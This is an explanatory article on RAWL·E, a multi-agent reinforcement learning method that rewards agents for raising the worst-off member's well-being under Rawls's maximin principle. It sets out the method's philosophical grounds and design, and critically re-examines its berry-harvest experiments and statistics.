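# RAWL·E: Agents That Learn Social Norms Under Rawls's Maximin Principle

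## Why give learning agents a principle from moral philosophy?

RAWL·E is a method for building artificial agents that learn social norms and earn a reward for improving the position of the worst-off member of their society. It is named after the American political philosopher John Rawls and applies his maximin principle, which is to choose whatever makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024) introduced the method in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* and tested it on small simulated societies whose members forage for berries. All three work in computer science at the University of Bristol. Jessica Woodgate studied philosophy at Sheffield before retraining, according to the *CV of Jessica Woodgate*.

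### Norms that agents learn for themselves

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. It observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number as its reward and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps each state to an action. The behavior it learns depends heavily on what the designer chose to reward.

When many agents learn side by side, the best action for each depends on what the others do, and shared patterns of behavior form. A norm is a pattern that a society has adopted, with the form "if these conditions hold, do this". Woodgate and colleagues count a norm as emerged once 90% of the agents follow it, a threshold taken from earlier research. A designer or central authority can also impose norms, but norms can emerge without one. Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022), in *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents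 for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, give the example of someone who answers the phone in a meeting and gets a scowl. If the benefit of taking urgent calls outweighs the scowls, the group may settle on ignoring calls in meetings unless they are urgent. If the scowls are severe enough, it may instead settle on answering urgent calls except in meetings.

Letting norms emerge suits designers who cannot foresee every situation, but it guarantees only that a norm is common. Suppose several agents share a field, each earning reward for what it eats, and some move faster than others. The slow ones lose every race for a ripe patch and waste energy on it, so they learn to give way. The norm "if a faster agent approaches, give way" then spreads and persists because no agent can earn more reward by changing its behavior alone, even though some go hungry. Woodgate and colleagues warn that purely self-interested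 agents can arrive at norms like this, which exploit some for the benefit of others.

### From what is to what ought to be

One remedy is to let agents learn consideration for others from the society around them. In some methods, agents follow the values that individuals or societies prefer. In others, they watch experts to learn which norm takes priority in which context, or infer a norm wherever somebody seems to act against their own interest. Woodgate and colleagues object to all of these methods because a statement about how things are does not by itself entail a statement about how they ought to be. Philosophers call this the is–ought gap and usually trace it to David Hume.

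1. An agent that learns norms from existing behaviour or preferences takes a description of its society as its standard of conduct.
2. Some of that behaviour, and some of those preferences, may be unjust.
3. That people do something, or prefer it, does not show that they ought to.
4. Such an agent therefore has no ground for rejecting an unjust norm and may help to spread it.
5. Principles of normative ethics, the part of moral philosophy that asks which actions are right and why, are prescriptive, and their justification does not depend on what a particular society happens to do.

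An agent that applies a principle from moral philosophy has an independent standard for judging the norms it meets. Woodgate and colleagues therefore hypothesize that appealing to Rawls will help ethical norms emerge.

The argument is strong against plain imitation, because an agent that learned by watching the field above would learn to give way. It is weaker against methods that aggregate preferences, because their defenders can deny the first premise. An agent that adds up everyone's preferences and acts on the sum is applying the rule that preferences ought to count, which is itself a moral principle, roughly a utilitarian one. If so, the dispute is over which principle to build in, and the is–ought gap cannot settle it.

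The fifth premise also requires a designer to choose maximin over its rivals. Woodgate and colleagues recommend it partly as "a widely respected fairness principle", but respect among philosophers is one more fact about what people happen to think. They grant that disagreement is common in ethics, that principles can conflict, and that a single principle may give unintuitive results or fail to favour any action. There is still a more modest case for writing the principle down. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2024), in *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems*, a survey of ethical principles in computer science, argue that using a principle makes the moral assumptions behind a choice explicit and so improves accountability. A norm that agents absorbed from their surroundings is much harder for critics to examine.

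### What maximin chooses

Take three invented ways of sharing food among three people.

| Distribution | First person | Second person | Third person | Total | Gap between most and least | Rule that prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 | 3 | 24 | 9 | Maximise the total |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 | Equalise shares |
| C | 9 | 7 | 6 | 22 | 3 | Maximin |

Maximin compares distributions only by their smallest share, which is 3 in A, 5 in B and 6 in C. It selects C despite the inequality because even the person with least has more there than under equal shares. The total in C is two units lower than in A, but maximin sets no limit on how large that loss can be. If the first two shares in A were raised to 100 each, maximin would still select C, since the third person would still have 3.

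The word "maximin" also has an older use in decision theory, where it names a rule for choosing under uncertainty. A person following it chooses the option whose worst possible result is best. Rawls's difference principle concerns distribution among people, and holds that social and economic inequalities must benefit the least advantaged. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls connects the two by imagining people who choose the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place in it they will occupy. He argues that the maximin rule is reasonable for such an uncertain choice and supports his principles of justice. But in the revised edition of 1999, he explains that he avoids calling the difference principle the "maximin criterion", because a rule for choice under great uncertainty and a principle of justice are very different things. The difference principle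 also applies only to the basic institutions of a society, and equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over it.

Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, applies Rawls at that institutional level. He sees the basic structure of society as made up of sociotechnical systems (people and technology working together), holds that AI increasingly shapes how these systems operate, and concludes that egalitarian norms of justice extend to AI in such settings. RAWL·E applies Rawls on a much smaller scale, to single actions by single agents. Woodgate and colleagues use "maximin" to mean raising the minimum experience in a society, and cite Rawls's 1958 article "Justice as Fairness" for it. This distributive sense is closer to the difference principle than to the decision rule, though how close is open to dispute.

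### The survey behind the choice

RAWL·E grew out of a longer programme of work. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) set out its aims in *Macro Ethics for Governing Equitable Sociotechnical Systems*, a short paper based on Woodgate's master's dissertation. Macro ethics is ethics applied to a whole system of people and agents, as opposed to one agent's choices. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022), an early version of the survey, mentions a smart-home agent that must decide when to put the heating on for residents who want different things. Under the distinction in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020), micro ethics covers how the agent should act given the household's norms, while macro ethics covers what those norms should be and whether they are fair. The short paper proposed three steps: categorise the ethical principles that AI research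 had not yet used, find systematic ways to build principles into agents' reasoning, and use these to give consistent answers when users' interests clash.

Woodgate and Ajmeri began the first step with their survey, which examined which ethical principles the AI and computer science literature had proposed, how researchers had operationalised them (turned them into something a program can compute), and what gaps remained. They searched the University of Bristol's online library and Google Scholar in May 2022, January 2023 and February 2024, pairing terms such as "agent" and "multi-agent" with the names of ethical theories. The first search returned 3.74 million results on Google Scholar alone. They looked through the first five pages of results from each source, applied their criteria and followed citations to other papers. The three rounds yielded 57, 10 and 14 papers, a total of 81. Woodgate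 and Ajmeri acknowledge that they covered only papers in English and may have missed relevant work in neighbouring fields.

Their taxonomy is a tree of 21 principles, including its three main branches. Deontology, which judges acts by rules, duties and rights, divides into egalitarianism, proportionalism (shares in proportion to contribution) and Kantian ethics. Virtue ethics, which starts from a person's character, has no subdivisions. Consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, includes utilitarianism, maximin, envy-freeness (nobody prefers another's share), the doctrine of double effect and "do no harm". The other ten are finer variants, such as equality of opportunity and rule utilitarianism. The tree is meant to sort uses of these principles in computing, and a program that applies maximin does compare outcomes. A philosopher might still dispute some of the placements, since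 Rawls described his own theory as deontological and double effect depends on what a person intends.

Most uses of maximin in the survey come from algorithmic fairness and from work on combining people's preferences. Diana and colleagues measure fairness by the worst outcome of any group, whereas other methods measure the differences between groups. Bakker and colleagues estimate people's preferences and pick the consensus that maximises expected agreement for the most dissenting member. Chen and Hooker combine maximin with utilitarianism to give the least advantaged priority while limiting how much everyone else can lose, which addresses the worry about the 100-unit shares above.

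The difficulty Woodgate and Ajmeri report with maximin is that it is too cautious. Their example, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares two gambles. The first offers a 70% chance of gaining £100 and a 30% chance of losing £30, and the second offers even chances of gaining or losing £10. Maximin favours the second because its worst result is a loss of only £10, but the first is worth £61 on average (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 30) and the second is worth nothing. They would keep maximin for cases where the worst outcome is unknown or could be catastrophic. They do not mention that the example involves one person gambling at known odds, so it counts against maximin as a decision rule but has little bearing on how to distribute gains and losses among people. Someone who holds the difference principle can take the first gamble and still object to a society in which one group collects the £100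 and another pays the £30.

Utilitarianism appears more often in this literature, usually as a rule that selects the action or norm with the greatest summed utility. According to the survey, utilitarianism may let a minority suffer for the greater good, cannot account for rights or for the distinction between killing and letting die, and may be infeasible because it requires computing the utility of every outcome. Researchers have implemented egalitarianism by dividing a resource equally, or by minimizing disparity in how well a system satisfies different people's preferences. The difficulty is that what counts as fair depends on context. A literacy test for voters would exclude people who had less access to schooling, while the same test for a job may seem appropriate if everyone has an equal opportunity to take it.

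The survey does not single out maximin as the best of these. Woodgate and colleagues choose it chiefly to address the first complaint against utilitarianism, that it can sacrifice a minority. For disagreements between principles in general, the survey cites the philosopher Pamela Robinson, who examines three kinds of solution. Designers can select a moral theory because they think it is true or because everyone could agree on it, reach a compromise through a method of social choice, or treat the disagreement itself as evidence about morality. A social choice compromise starts from the views people actually hold, so it brings back the problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is". In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) later used several principles at once in a method called PriENE.

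The survey's overview of techniques lists no work that puts maximin into reinforcement learning, a gap that did point towards RAWL·E. However, two teams, led by Zimmer in 2021 and Balakrishnan in 2022, had already built Rawlsian ethics into learning agents. Woodgate and colleagues cite both, and claim as new the combination of Rawlsian ethics with explicit norms that emerge among the agents.

### Two earlier systems

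Ajmeri had worked on both of the systems that come closest to this combination. Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Elessar*, designed agents that choose how widely to share a phone user's location while taking companions into account. For each option the agent works out how far every value of every person (privacy, pleasure, recognition, security) falls short of the best result available, with weights for how much the person cares. S is the sum of these shortfalls and R is the largest of them. The agent then rescales both across the options and combines them:

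Q = k × (S − lowest S) / (highest S − lowest S) + (1 − k) × (R − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R)

A lower Q is better, and k sets the balance between the group (S) and the worst shortfall (R). In the running example, a student named Frank is in Times Square with his uncle Harold, who values his privacy highly. Telling everyone gives S = 4.5 and R = 4, telling common friends gives S = 6 and R = 4, and telling only Frank's mother gives S = 5 and R = 2. With k at 0.5, Q is 0.50 for telling everyone, 1.00 for telling common friends and 0.17 for telling only the mother, so the agent tells only her.

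Ajmeri and colleagues present this as conforming to Rawls's maximin, but R measures the worst shortfall on a single value, and a person has several values. If one adds up each person's shortfalls, which they do not discuss, telling only the mother gives Frank a total of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and Harold 0, while telling everyone gives Harold 4 and Frank 0.5. Protecting the worst-off *person* would then mean telling everyone. Who is worst off depends on what one measures, so any agent that applies maximin has this problem.

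Elessar still did better on the worst case in simulations. Ajmeri and colleagues built societies of 580 agents from the survey answers of 58 university students. With mixed attitudes to privacy, the worst individual experience averaged −0.568 under Elessar and −1.154 under a majority rule, and the average experience was slightly better too (1.305 against 1.276). Where most users were casual about privacy, the majority rule gave a slightly better average, but Elessar still did better on the worst case. According to Woodgate and colleagues, these agents do not learn from experience; they calculate each choice from current preferences and norms. Ajmeri and colleagues left open how norms would emerge in a society of such agents.

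The agents of Agrawal and colleagues learn, and their norms emerge as explicit if-then rules. Each agent decides whether to ring its user's phone, and it learns from a weighted sum of the payoffs to the person called, the caller and the people nearby. In societies that weighted everyone's payoff equally, and whose agents explained their actions to one another, a single norm emerged, which was to always ring. Average experience rose to 1.94, compared with 1.21 for agents that learned without explanations. But when a stranger calls casually, ringing lowers the payoff of the person called from +1.5 to −1.5 and raises the caller's only from −0.5 to +0.5. The norm persists despite this because most calls are more welcome.

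Woodgate and colleagues object that norms that maximise a sum of payoffs may be unfair to some agents. The phone example is fairly mild, since every agent in that simulation both makes and receives calls, and the losses may even out. Maximising a sum does more harm when the same agents always lose, as the slow ones do in the field. Woodgate and colleagues therefore gave their agents a separate ethics module that checks how each action affects the lowest well-being in the group.

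## How does a RAWL·E agent decide and learn?

A RAWL·E agent runs three modules in turn at every time step. The interaction module chooses an action and learns from its result. The ethics module converts the change in the worst-off agent's position into a reward or a penalty, and the norms module records what the agent did.

### Choosing an action

Four agents share a grid on which berries grow. An agent can move north, east, south or west, eat a berry from its bag, or throw one to another agent, and at each step it also forages at the spot where it stands. Before acting it observes its own health, the berries it carries, the distance to the nearest berry, and the well-being of every agent. Woodgate and colleagues define well-being as the number of steps an agent has left to live:

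well-being = (health + berries carried × 0.1) / 0.01

Here 0.1 is the health an agent gains by eating a berry and 0.01 is the health it loses at each step, so one berry keeps an agent alive for ten steps. (The paper gives the loss as −0.01, but the formula needs the positive value, since otherwise every score would be negative.) A berry in the bag counts as much as one already eaten, so eating leaves well-being unchanged. An agent with 0.02 health and three berries scores 32, although it will die in two steps unless it eats.

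The printed parameters are inconsistent with the reported episode lengths. An agent starts with 5.0 health, enough to live for 500 steps, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so no agent could starve before the end. Yet the reported episodes average between 38 and 48 steps, even though an episode stops early only if every agent has died. At least one printed value must differ from what Woodgate and colleagues ran, and they do not mention the discrepancy.

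The agent feeds its observation into a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network, here with two hidden layers of 128 units. For each available action, the network estimates the long-run reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. This estimate is the action's Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. During training, it sometimes picks an action at random instead, so that it tries actions it would otherwise miss.

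The agent stores each experience (what it observed, what it did, what reward it got and what it observed next) in a buffer. At every step it draws 64 of these at random and computes a target for each:

target = r′ + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state)

In this standard DQN formula, r′ is the reward for the step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent adjusts its network to bring its estimates closer to the targets. It measures the error with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few extreme outcomes cannot change the network too much. The Q-values in the target come from a second copy of the network, which the agent updates only every 50 steps so that the target doesn't move with each adjustment.

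### The sanction

So far this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and the baseline agents do all of it too. What the ethics module adds is a change to the reward. It takes two lists of everyone's well-being, one from before the action and one from after, finds the lowest value in each, and issues a sanction F:

- F = +ξ if the lowest value rose
- F = 0 if it stayed the same
- F = −ξ if it fell

Woodgate and colleagues set ξ at 0.4. They adapted the underlying function, which maps a distribution of resources to each agent's well-being, from Derek Leben's 2020 work on fairness in machine learning. The sanction is self-directed, so no other agent feels it. The longer version of their paper compares a positive sanction to happiness from helping others and a negative one to guilt, but the conference version omits this comparison.

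The interaction module then adds the sanction to the reward r from the environment:

r′ = r + F

Adding a signal to the reward to steer learning is called reward shaping. The ethics module runs only after the agent has acted, so it never proposes or vetoes an action. Maximin influences the agent's decisions through the Q-values, as the network gradually learns which actions lead to higher r′ in which situations.

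The environmental rewards also differ between the two societies.

| Event | Baseline | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Survive the episode | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Eat a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Forage where a berry is growing | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Throw a berry | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try to eat without berries | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Try to throw without berries, without enough health or without a recipient | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Die | −1.0 | −1.0 |
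| Raise the minimum experience | 0 | +0.4 |
| Make no difference to the minimum experience | 0 | 0 |
| Fail to improve the minimum experience | 0 | −0.4 |

Woodgate and colleagues lowered the RAWL·E agents' rewards for eating and foraging so that the sanction would not give them more reward overall. As a result, the societies differ in more than the ethics module. Baseline agents also earn 0.5 for throwing a berry, so they have some reason to share.

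### A berry to spare

Suppose agents A, B, C and D have 90, 40, 25 and 5 steps to live, and A holds the only berry. Of A's 90 steps, 80 come from its health of 0.8 and 10 from the berry. A can throw the berry, because throwing requires at least 0.6 health.

If A throws the berry to D, D gains ten steps and everyone loses one as time passes, which leaves the four at 79, 39, 24 and 14. A earns 0.5 for the throw and another 0.4 from the ethics module because the minimum has risen from 5 to 14, for a total of 0.9. If A eats the berry instead, the four stand at 89, 39, 24 and 4. A earns 0.8 for eating but loses 0.4 because the minimum has fallen from 5 to 4, for a total of 0.4.

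A baseline agent in A's place would earn more immediate reward for eating (1.0) than for throwing (0.5), whereas the RAWL·E agent earns more for throwing. This comparison shows that the sanction encourages sharing, but it does not settle what either agent will learn, because the Q-values also include later rewards.

The example assumes that A throws the berry to D, but Woodgate and colleagues list "throw" as a single action and do not specify how an agent picks the recipient. If A picked one of the other three agents at random, throwing would raise the minimum only one time in three. It would then earn 0.5 + (0.4 − 0.4 − 0.4) / 3 on average, or about 0.37, slightly less than the 0.4 for eating.

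The sanction also takes the agent's own position into account. If D picks up a berry, it raises the minimum from 5 to 14 and earns 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, more than the 1.0 a baseline agent gets for foraging. Maximin, as Woodgate and colleagues apply it, thus encourages the worst-off agent to look after itself and the others to help.

### Which rule did the agents follow?

Under the equation, an agent receives a penalty whenever the minimum falls, which happens by default because health decays at every step. For example, B has no berries and cannot help anyone. B walks one square, D drops from 5 to 4, and B receives −0.4 for a drop it could not have prevented.

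However, Woodgate and colleagues give a different rule when they list the rewards. An agent receives −0.4 only if it "could have improved the minimum experience but did not", and 0 if it had no such option. This is much closer to how people usually assign blame. Under this rule, B would get no penalty, while A would still get one for eating the berry.

It is also unclear when the second list of well-being is taken. Agents act one at a time in random order, and in the printed procedure each updates its health during its own turn. If the ethics module compares the lists at the end of that turn, only the acting agent's health has decayed, whereas if it compares them at the end of the whole step, every agent's has. The table gives the sanction in each case, starting from 90, 40, 25 and 5.

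| What happens | Equation, everyone's health decays | Equation, only the acting agent's health decays | Missed-chance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A throws its berry to D | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| A eats its berry | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| B, with no berries, walks | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| D, with no berries, walks and finds nothing | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

A prefers sharing in all three versions, since throwing to D earns 0.9 and eating earns 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4 respectively. The versions differ mainly in how they treat agents that have nothing to give. In the last row, the hungriest agent in the society receives a penalty for being hungry under any reading of the timing.

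If every action open to an agent brings the same −0.4, the penalty does not change which action is best at that moment, but it can matter when an action affects how long the agent lives. Fifty steps at −0.4 add up to −20 before discounting, while dying brings a single penalty of −1.0. An agent that could neither find food nor help anyone would therefore lose less reward by dying early, which Woodgate and colleagues surely did not intend.

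Comparing the minimum before and after the whole step would also reward agents for what others did. If B threw a berry to D, the minimum would rise in every agent's comparison, so A would receive +0.4 even though it had eaten its own berry in that step.

The printed algorithm for the ethics module follows the equation. Its only inputs are the two lists of well-being, which don't show what other actions the agent could have taken or what each would have achieved, so the algorithm could not apply the missed-chance rule without more information. When Woodgate and Ajmeri described their later method, PriENE, they again made sanctions depend on whether utility "improved, worsened, or did not change", which matches the equation. But PriENE has its own code, so it is weak evidence about the earlier experiments. The RAWL·E paper leaves open which rule the agents trained on, but checking the code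 would settle it. Woodgate and colleagues deposited that code on Zenodo, a public research archive.

An agent's death causes another problem under either rule, because the paper does not specify whether dead agents stay in the list of well-being. Suppose D has one step left and then dies. If the list includes only living agents, the minimum rises from 1 to C's 24, and any agent that compares the minimum before and after D's removal gets a reward for D's death. If D stays in the list with a score of 0, the minimum stays at 0 for the rest of the episode, however much the other agents share. Woodgate and Ajmeri count only living agents in PriENE, so the first problem can arise there.

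### Small gains, large gains and ties

The sanction depends only on the direction of a change in the minimum, not its size. If C starts at 7 instead, the four stand at 90, 40, 7 and 5. When A throws its berry to D, D rises to 14 and C, now at 6, becomes the worst off. The minimum has risen by one step instead of nine, but A still earns +0.4.

Over time, this can make the total misleading. Suppose a berry raises D's well-being from 5 to 14, and it then falls by one per step, returning to 5 after nine steps. If D remains the worst off throughout and everyone's health decays between comparisons, the equation gives one reward and nine penalties, for a total of 0.4 − 3.6 = −3.2. If a society kept its worst-off member at a steady level by sharing a berry every ten steps, its total would keep falling.

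Ties are worse, because the sanction may then discourage help. Suppose C and D are both at 5, and A is again at 90 with one berry. A can rescue only one of them at a time. If it throws the berry to D, C falls to 4, which lowers the minimum, so the equation gives −0.4. A earns 0.1 for throwing and 0.4 for eating. Under the missed-chance rule, no single action could have raised the minimum, so the sanction is 0 either way, and A earns 0.5 for throwing and 0.8 for eating. Under either rule, A earns more immediately by eating, as a baseline agent would, although C and D are close to starving.

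An agent that looks further ahead might still help if it had two berries. Under the equation, throwing one to D and then one to C earns 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 before discounting, because the second throw lifts the minimum from 4 to 13. Eating both earns 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Under the missed-chance rule, eating both earns more than throwing both, with 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for the meals and 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 for the throws. So the rule that treats a helpless agent more fairly gives a weaker incentive to start helping when two agents are tied.

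Leximin, a refinement of maximin, was designed for ties. It compares the worst-off positions first and, if these are equal, compares the second-worst, then the third-worst, and so on until it finds a difference. With one berry, the two options leave these results, sorted from lowest to highest:

- A throws the berry to D: 4, 14, 39, 79
- A eats the berry: 4, 4, 39, 89

Maximin is indifferent, since the lowest score is 4 in both. Leximin selects the throw because 14 is more than 4.

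Replacing maximin with leximin in the ethics module would not be enough, though, because the module compares the situation after an action with the situation before it, which was 5, 5, 40, 90. If everyone's health decays in between, the lowest score drops from 5 to 4 whatever A does, and leximin would stop there and register a loss. The module would have to compare an action's result with the results the alternatives would have had. This would also avoid the penalty for unavoidable decay, but it requires a way to predict the results of actions the agent did not take.

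### What the norms module records

After the agent learns from the step, the norms module stores what the agent did as an if-then rule, called a behaviour. To keep the number of rules manageable, the "if" part covers only some of what the agent observed. Woodgate and colleagues give an example from their simulations: if an agent has high health and a medium number of berries, and a neighbour's well-being is low, then it throws.

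If the rule is already in the agent's store, the module updates its fitness. Otherwise it adds the rule. Fitness combines how often the agent has used the behaviour, the reward it brought and its age:

fitness = times used × r′ × λ^age

The decay rate λ makes old behaviours count for less. With an invented λ of 0.9, a throw that an agent has used ten times for a reward of 0.9 has a fitness of 9 when new and about 5.3 at age five. Eating, used equally often for 0.4, would have 4 and about 2.4. Since r′ includes the sanction, behaviours that help the worst off tend to score higher. Every ten steps, if the store has outgrown its capacity, the module deletes the least fit rules. (A behaviour with a negative reward behaves oddly under this formula, since its fitness rises towards zero as it ages.)

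At each step the agents compare their stores, and a behaviour that 90% of them share enters a norm base shared by the whole society. In a society of fewer than ten agents, a norm therefore requires all of them. An agent's store gains a rule the first time the agent acts on it, so in a society of four, agents that have each thrown a berry once in a given situation can establish a norm, provided none of them has deleted the rule. They don't have to throw on 90% of the occasions when the situation arises, and "eat" could become a norm for the same situation alongside "throw".

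In the printed algorithms, the norm base does not affect what an agent does. The DQN chooses actions based on the observed state, and the listed observations (health, berries, distance to a berry and everyone's well-being) do not include norms. The norms module runs last and returns nothing to the other two modules. Agents are not penalized for breaking a norm, because the sanction depends only on the lowest well-being.

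The phrase "norm-learning agents" in the paper's title is therefore slightly misleading. Each agent learns a policy, and the norms module describes patterns the policies share. The description is useful because an if-then rule is far easier to read than the weights of a neural network. But in the phone example from Agrawal and colleagues, a scowl gives the person who answered the phone a reason to comply next time. A RAWL·E agent throws a berry because its own network predicts that throwing will be rewarded, and the fact that others follow a norm gives it no comparable reason to comply.

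## Did societies of RAWL·E agents become fairer?

Woodgate and colleagues compared societies of RAWL·E agents with baseline societies in two versions of the berry harvest. Under RAWL·E, well-being was more equal in both versions and the worst-off agent had more of it, but the agents ate only slightly more berries.

### Two unequal harvests

Each episode starts with four agents and 12 berries placed randomly on a grid, and it lasts at most 50 steps. A new berry grows only after an agent has eaten one, so an agent that fills its bag leaves fewer for the others to find. Woodgate and colleagues ran 2,000 test episodes for each society.

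In the capabilities harvest, agents roam freely over an 8-by-4 grid. Tall agents can see and pick only the berries in trees, and short agents only those on the ground. In the allotment harvest, on a 16-by-4 grid, each agent can pick berries only from its own plot in a community garden, and some plots grow more than others. In both harvests, an agent can throw a berry to another agent that could not have picked it.

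These worlds are very simple, which Woodgate and colleagues list as a threat to the validity of their results. They aimed to show how a program can apply an ethical principle and did not try to make the setting realistic.

### Inequality and the worst-off agent

They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and rises as the gaps grow:

Gini = (sum of the gaps between every pair of agents) / (number of agents × total)

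The four agents from the earlier example have 90, 40, 25 and 5 steps to live. The six gaps between pairs of agents add up to 270 and the total is 160, so the index is 270 / (4 × 160), or 0.42. If A throws its berry to D, the agents have 79, 39, 24 and 14 steps left and the index falls to 0.34. If A eats the berry, the index rises to 0.43. With four agents, the index cannot exceed 0.75, its value when one agent has all the steps.

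The other measures are minimum experience (the lowest score in the society), social welfare (the total) and robustness (the length of the episode). Woodgate and colleagues computed the Gini index, minimum experience and social welfare for both well-being and berries eaten.

They measured the size of a difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the observations around them. They call a d below 0.2 negligible and one of 0.8 or more large. They also ran a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the observations from both societies together and gives the probability, p, of a ranking at least this lopsided if the societies did not differ. They counted results with p below 0.01 as significant.

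| Measure | Capabilities: baseline | Capabilities: RAWL·E | d | Allotment: baseline | Allotment: RAWL·E | d | Reported as significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.58 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.58 | Both harvests |
| Gini of berries eaten | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 1.32 | Both harvests |
| Minimum well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 3.71 | 7.18 | 10.82 | 3.09 | Both harvests |
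| Minimum berries eaten | 3.62 | 3.98 | 0.15 | 3.79 | 4.50 | 0.27 | Neither |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 0.45 | 51.50 | 59.80 | 0.64 | Allotment only |
| Total berries eaten | 16.52 | 16.96 | 0.04 | 18.94 | 20.60 | 0.14 | Neither |
| Episode length | 38.07 | 40.50 | 0.18 | 47.36 | 48.19 | 0.11 | Both harvests |

The worst-off agent's well-being was 32% higher under RAWL·E than in the baseline society in the capabilities harvest, and 51% higher in the allotment harvest. The paper does not discuss the combined well-being of the other agents, which is the total minus the minimum. In the capabilities harvest, it barely changed (29.44 in the baseline society and 29.36 under RAWL·E), so almost all the gain went to whoever was worst off. In the allotment harvest, it rose from 44.32 to 48.98, so the others gained too.

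Woodgate and colleagues find the improvement "more apparent" in the allotment harvest and attribute this to its smaller grid, where agents have to navigate around one another to reach berries. The absolute gains in well-being were larger in the allotment harvest. However, the effect on minimum well-being, measured by d, was larger in the capabilities harvest (3.71 against 3.09), although their text calls 3.09 the largest. They also ran the allotment harvest on an 8 by 4 grid, the same size as the capabilities harvest grid, but did not print those figures, which would have tested their explanation.

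Episode length is a poor measure of fairness. An episode ends early only when the last agent dies, so its length is the lifespan of the longest-lived agent, up to 50 steps. A society where three agents starve and one survives scores as well as one where all four survive. The paper does not report the number of deaths, which would be far more informative. That number would also help in interpreting the minimum, since it too may rise when the weakest agent dies.

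### More well-being, few extra berries

Well-being includes the berries in an agent's bag, whereas consumption includes only those it has eaten. When one agent throws a berry to another, the recipient's well-being rises at once, even if it never eats the berry. Sharing can therefore raise the minimum well-being considerably while consumption stays much the same. RAWL·E agents may also have carried more berries, because they received a smaller reward for eating than baseline agents did (0.8 against 1.0). If so, part of the gain in well-being came from uneaten berries, which keep an agent alive only if it eats them in time. The paper does not report how many berries the agents carried.

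Even so, Woodgate and colleagues conclude that social welfare improved, "indicated by higher cumulative resource consumption". But they found no significant difference in total consumption in either harvest. Total well-being in the allotment harvest would have supported the claim better.

The weak result for consumption may be partly due to the statistics. In their graph captions, Woodgate and colleagues describe well-being and berries as summed over all episodes at each step. This suggests that they calculated the averages and spreads from the 50 steps of one averaged episode, not from 2,000 separate episodes. They do not state this explicitly, but the printed numbers fit this reading well.

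- A count that climbs steadily from zero has a standard deviation of about 0.58 times its average. The eight standard deviations printed for minimum and total berries are all between 0.60 and 0.67 times the average.
- With 2,000 independent episodes per society, a d of 0.27 would give a test statistic of roughly 0.27 × √(2000 / 2) = 8.5, far above the 2.6 needed for p < 0.01. With 50 steps it would be 0.27 × √(50 / 2) = 1.35, which is not significant, as reported.

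(They say they chose the Mann–Whitney test because the sample size k is small, and elsewhere k is the number of agents. The sample cannot have been four agents per society, since the lowest p that a two-sided test can then produce is 2/70, or 0.029.)

If the observations are steps, d for berries will almost inevitably be small. Both societies start at zero and the number of berries eaten rises over time, so the spread within each society mostly reflects the passage of time and is much larger than any difference between them. The differences could therefore be real despite a small d. In the allotment harvest, the agent that ate least averaged 19% more berries under RAWL·E, and the society as a whole averaged 9% more. In their later work on PriENE, Woodgate and Ajmeri avoided this problem by counting berries at the end of each episode.

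The large effects on well-being need the same caution. A d of 3.09 would mean that the average RAWL·E curve runs well above the average baseline curve. It would not measure how often the worst-off agent in a single RAWL·E episode did better than the worst-off agent in a baseline episode. The p-values would also be unreliable, because the test assumes independent observations and the minimum at step 21 depends heavily on the minimum at step 20.

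### The norms that emerged

Norms of throwing berries emerged in both kinds of society, but RAWL·E agents used them more. In the capabilities harvest, a cooperative norm was used 26.58 times on average in RAWL·E societies and 14.61 times in baseline societies. In the allotment harvest, the averages were 41.94 and 26.32. The norms' average fitness was also higher in RAWL·E societies (57.62 against 25.61, and 64.34 against 46.50), but fitness is a less neutral measure because the sanction raises the fitness of helpful throws only in those societies.

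The effect sizes printed beside these figures are wrong. For use in the capabilities harvest, the standard deviations are 16.40 and 20.54, which gives

d = (26.58 − 14.61) / √((16.40² + 20.54²) / 2) = 0.64

where the paper has 0.25. Unequal numbers of norms in the two groups cannot explain the gap, because dividing by the larger standard deviation alone still gives 0.58. For use in the allotment harvest, the same calculation gives 0.54 where the paper has 0.26. For fitness it gives 0.49 in the capabilities harvest and 0.20 in the allotment harvest, where the paper has 0.30 and 0.26. Three of the four effects are thus larger than Woodgate and colleagues claim.

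Woodgate and colleagues also report that the cooperative norms were more general under RAWL·E. They pooled every norm that emerged in any of the 2,000 episodes and merged rules that led to the same action. For example, all the rules for agents without berries became "if no berries, then move". In the capabilities harvest, the merged list for RAWL·E includes "if high health, then throw", while the baseline's throwing rules depend on more specific conditions. They take this to mean that cooperation under RAWL·E covers a wider range of circumstances.

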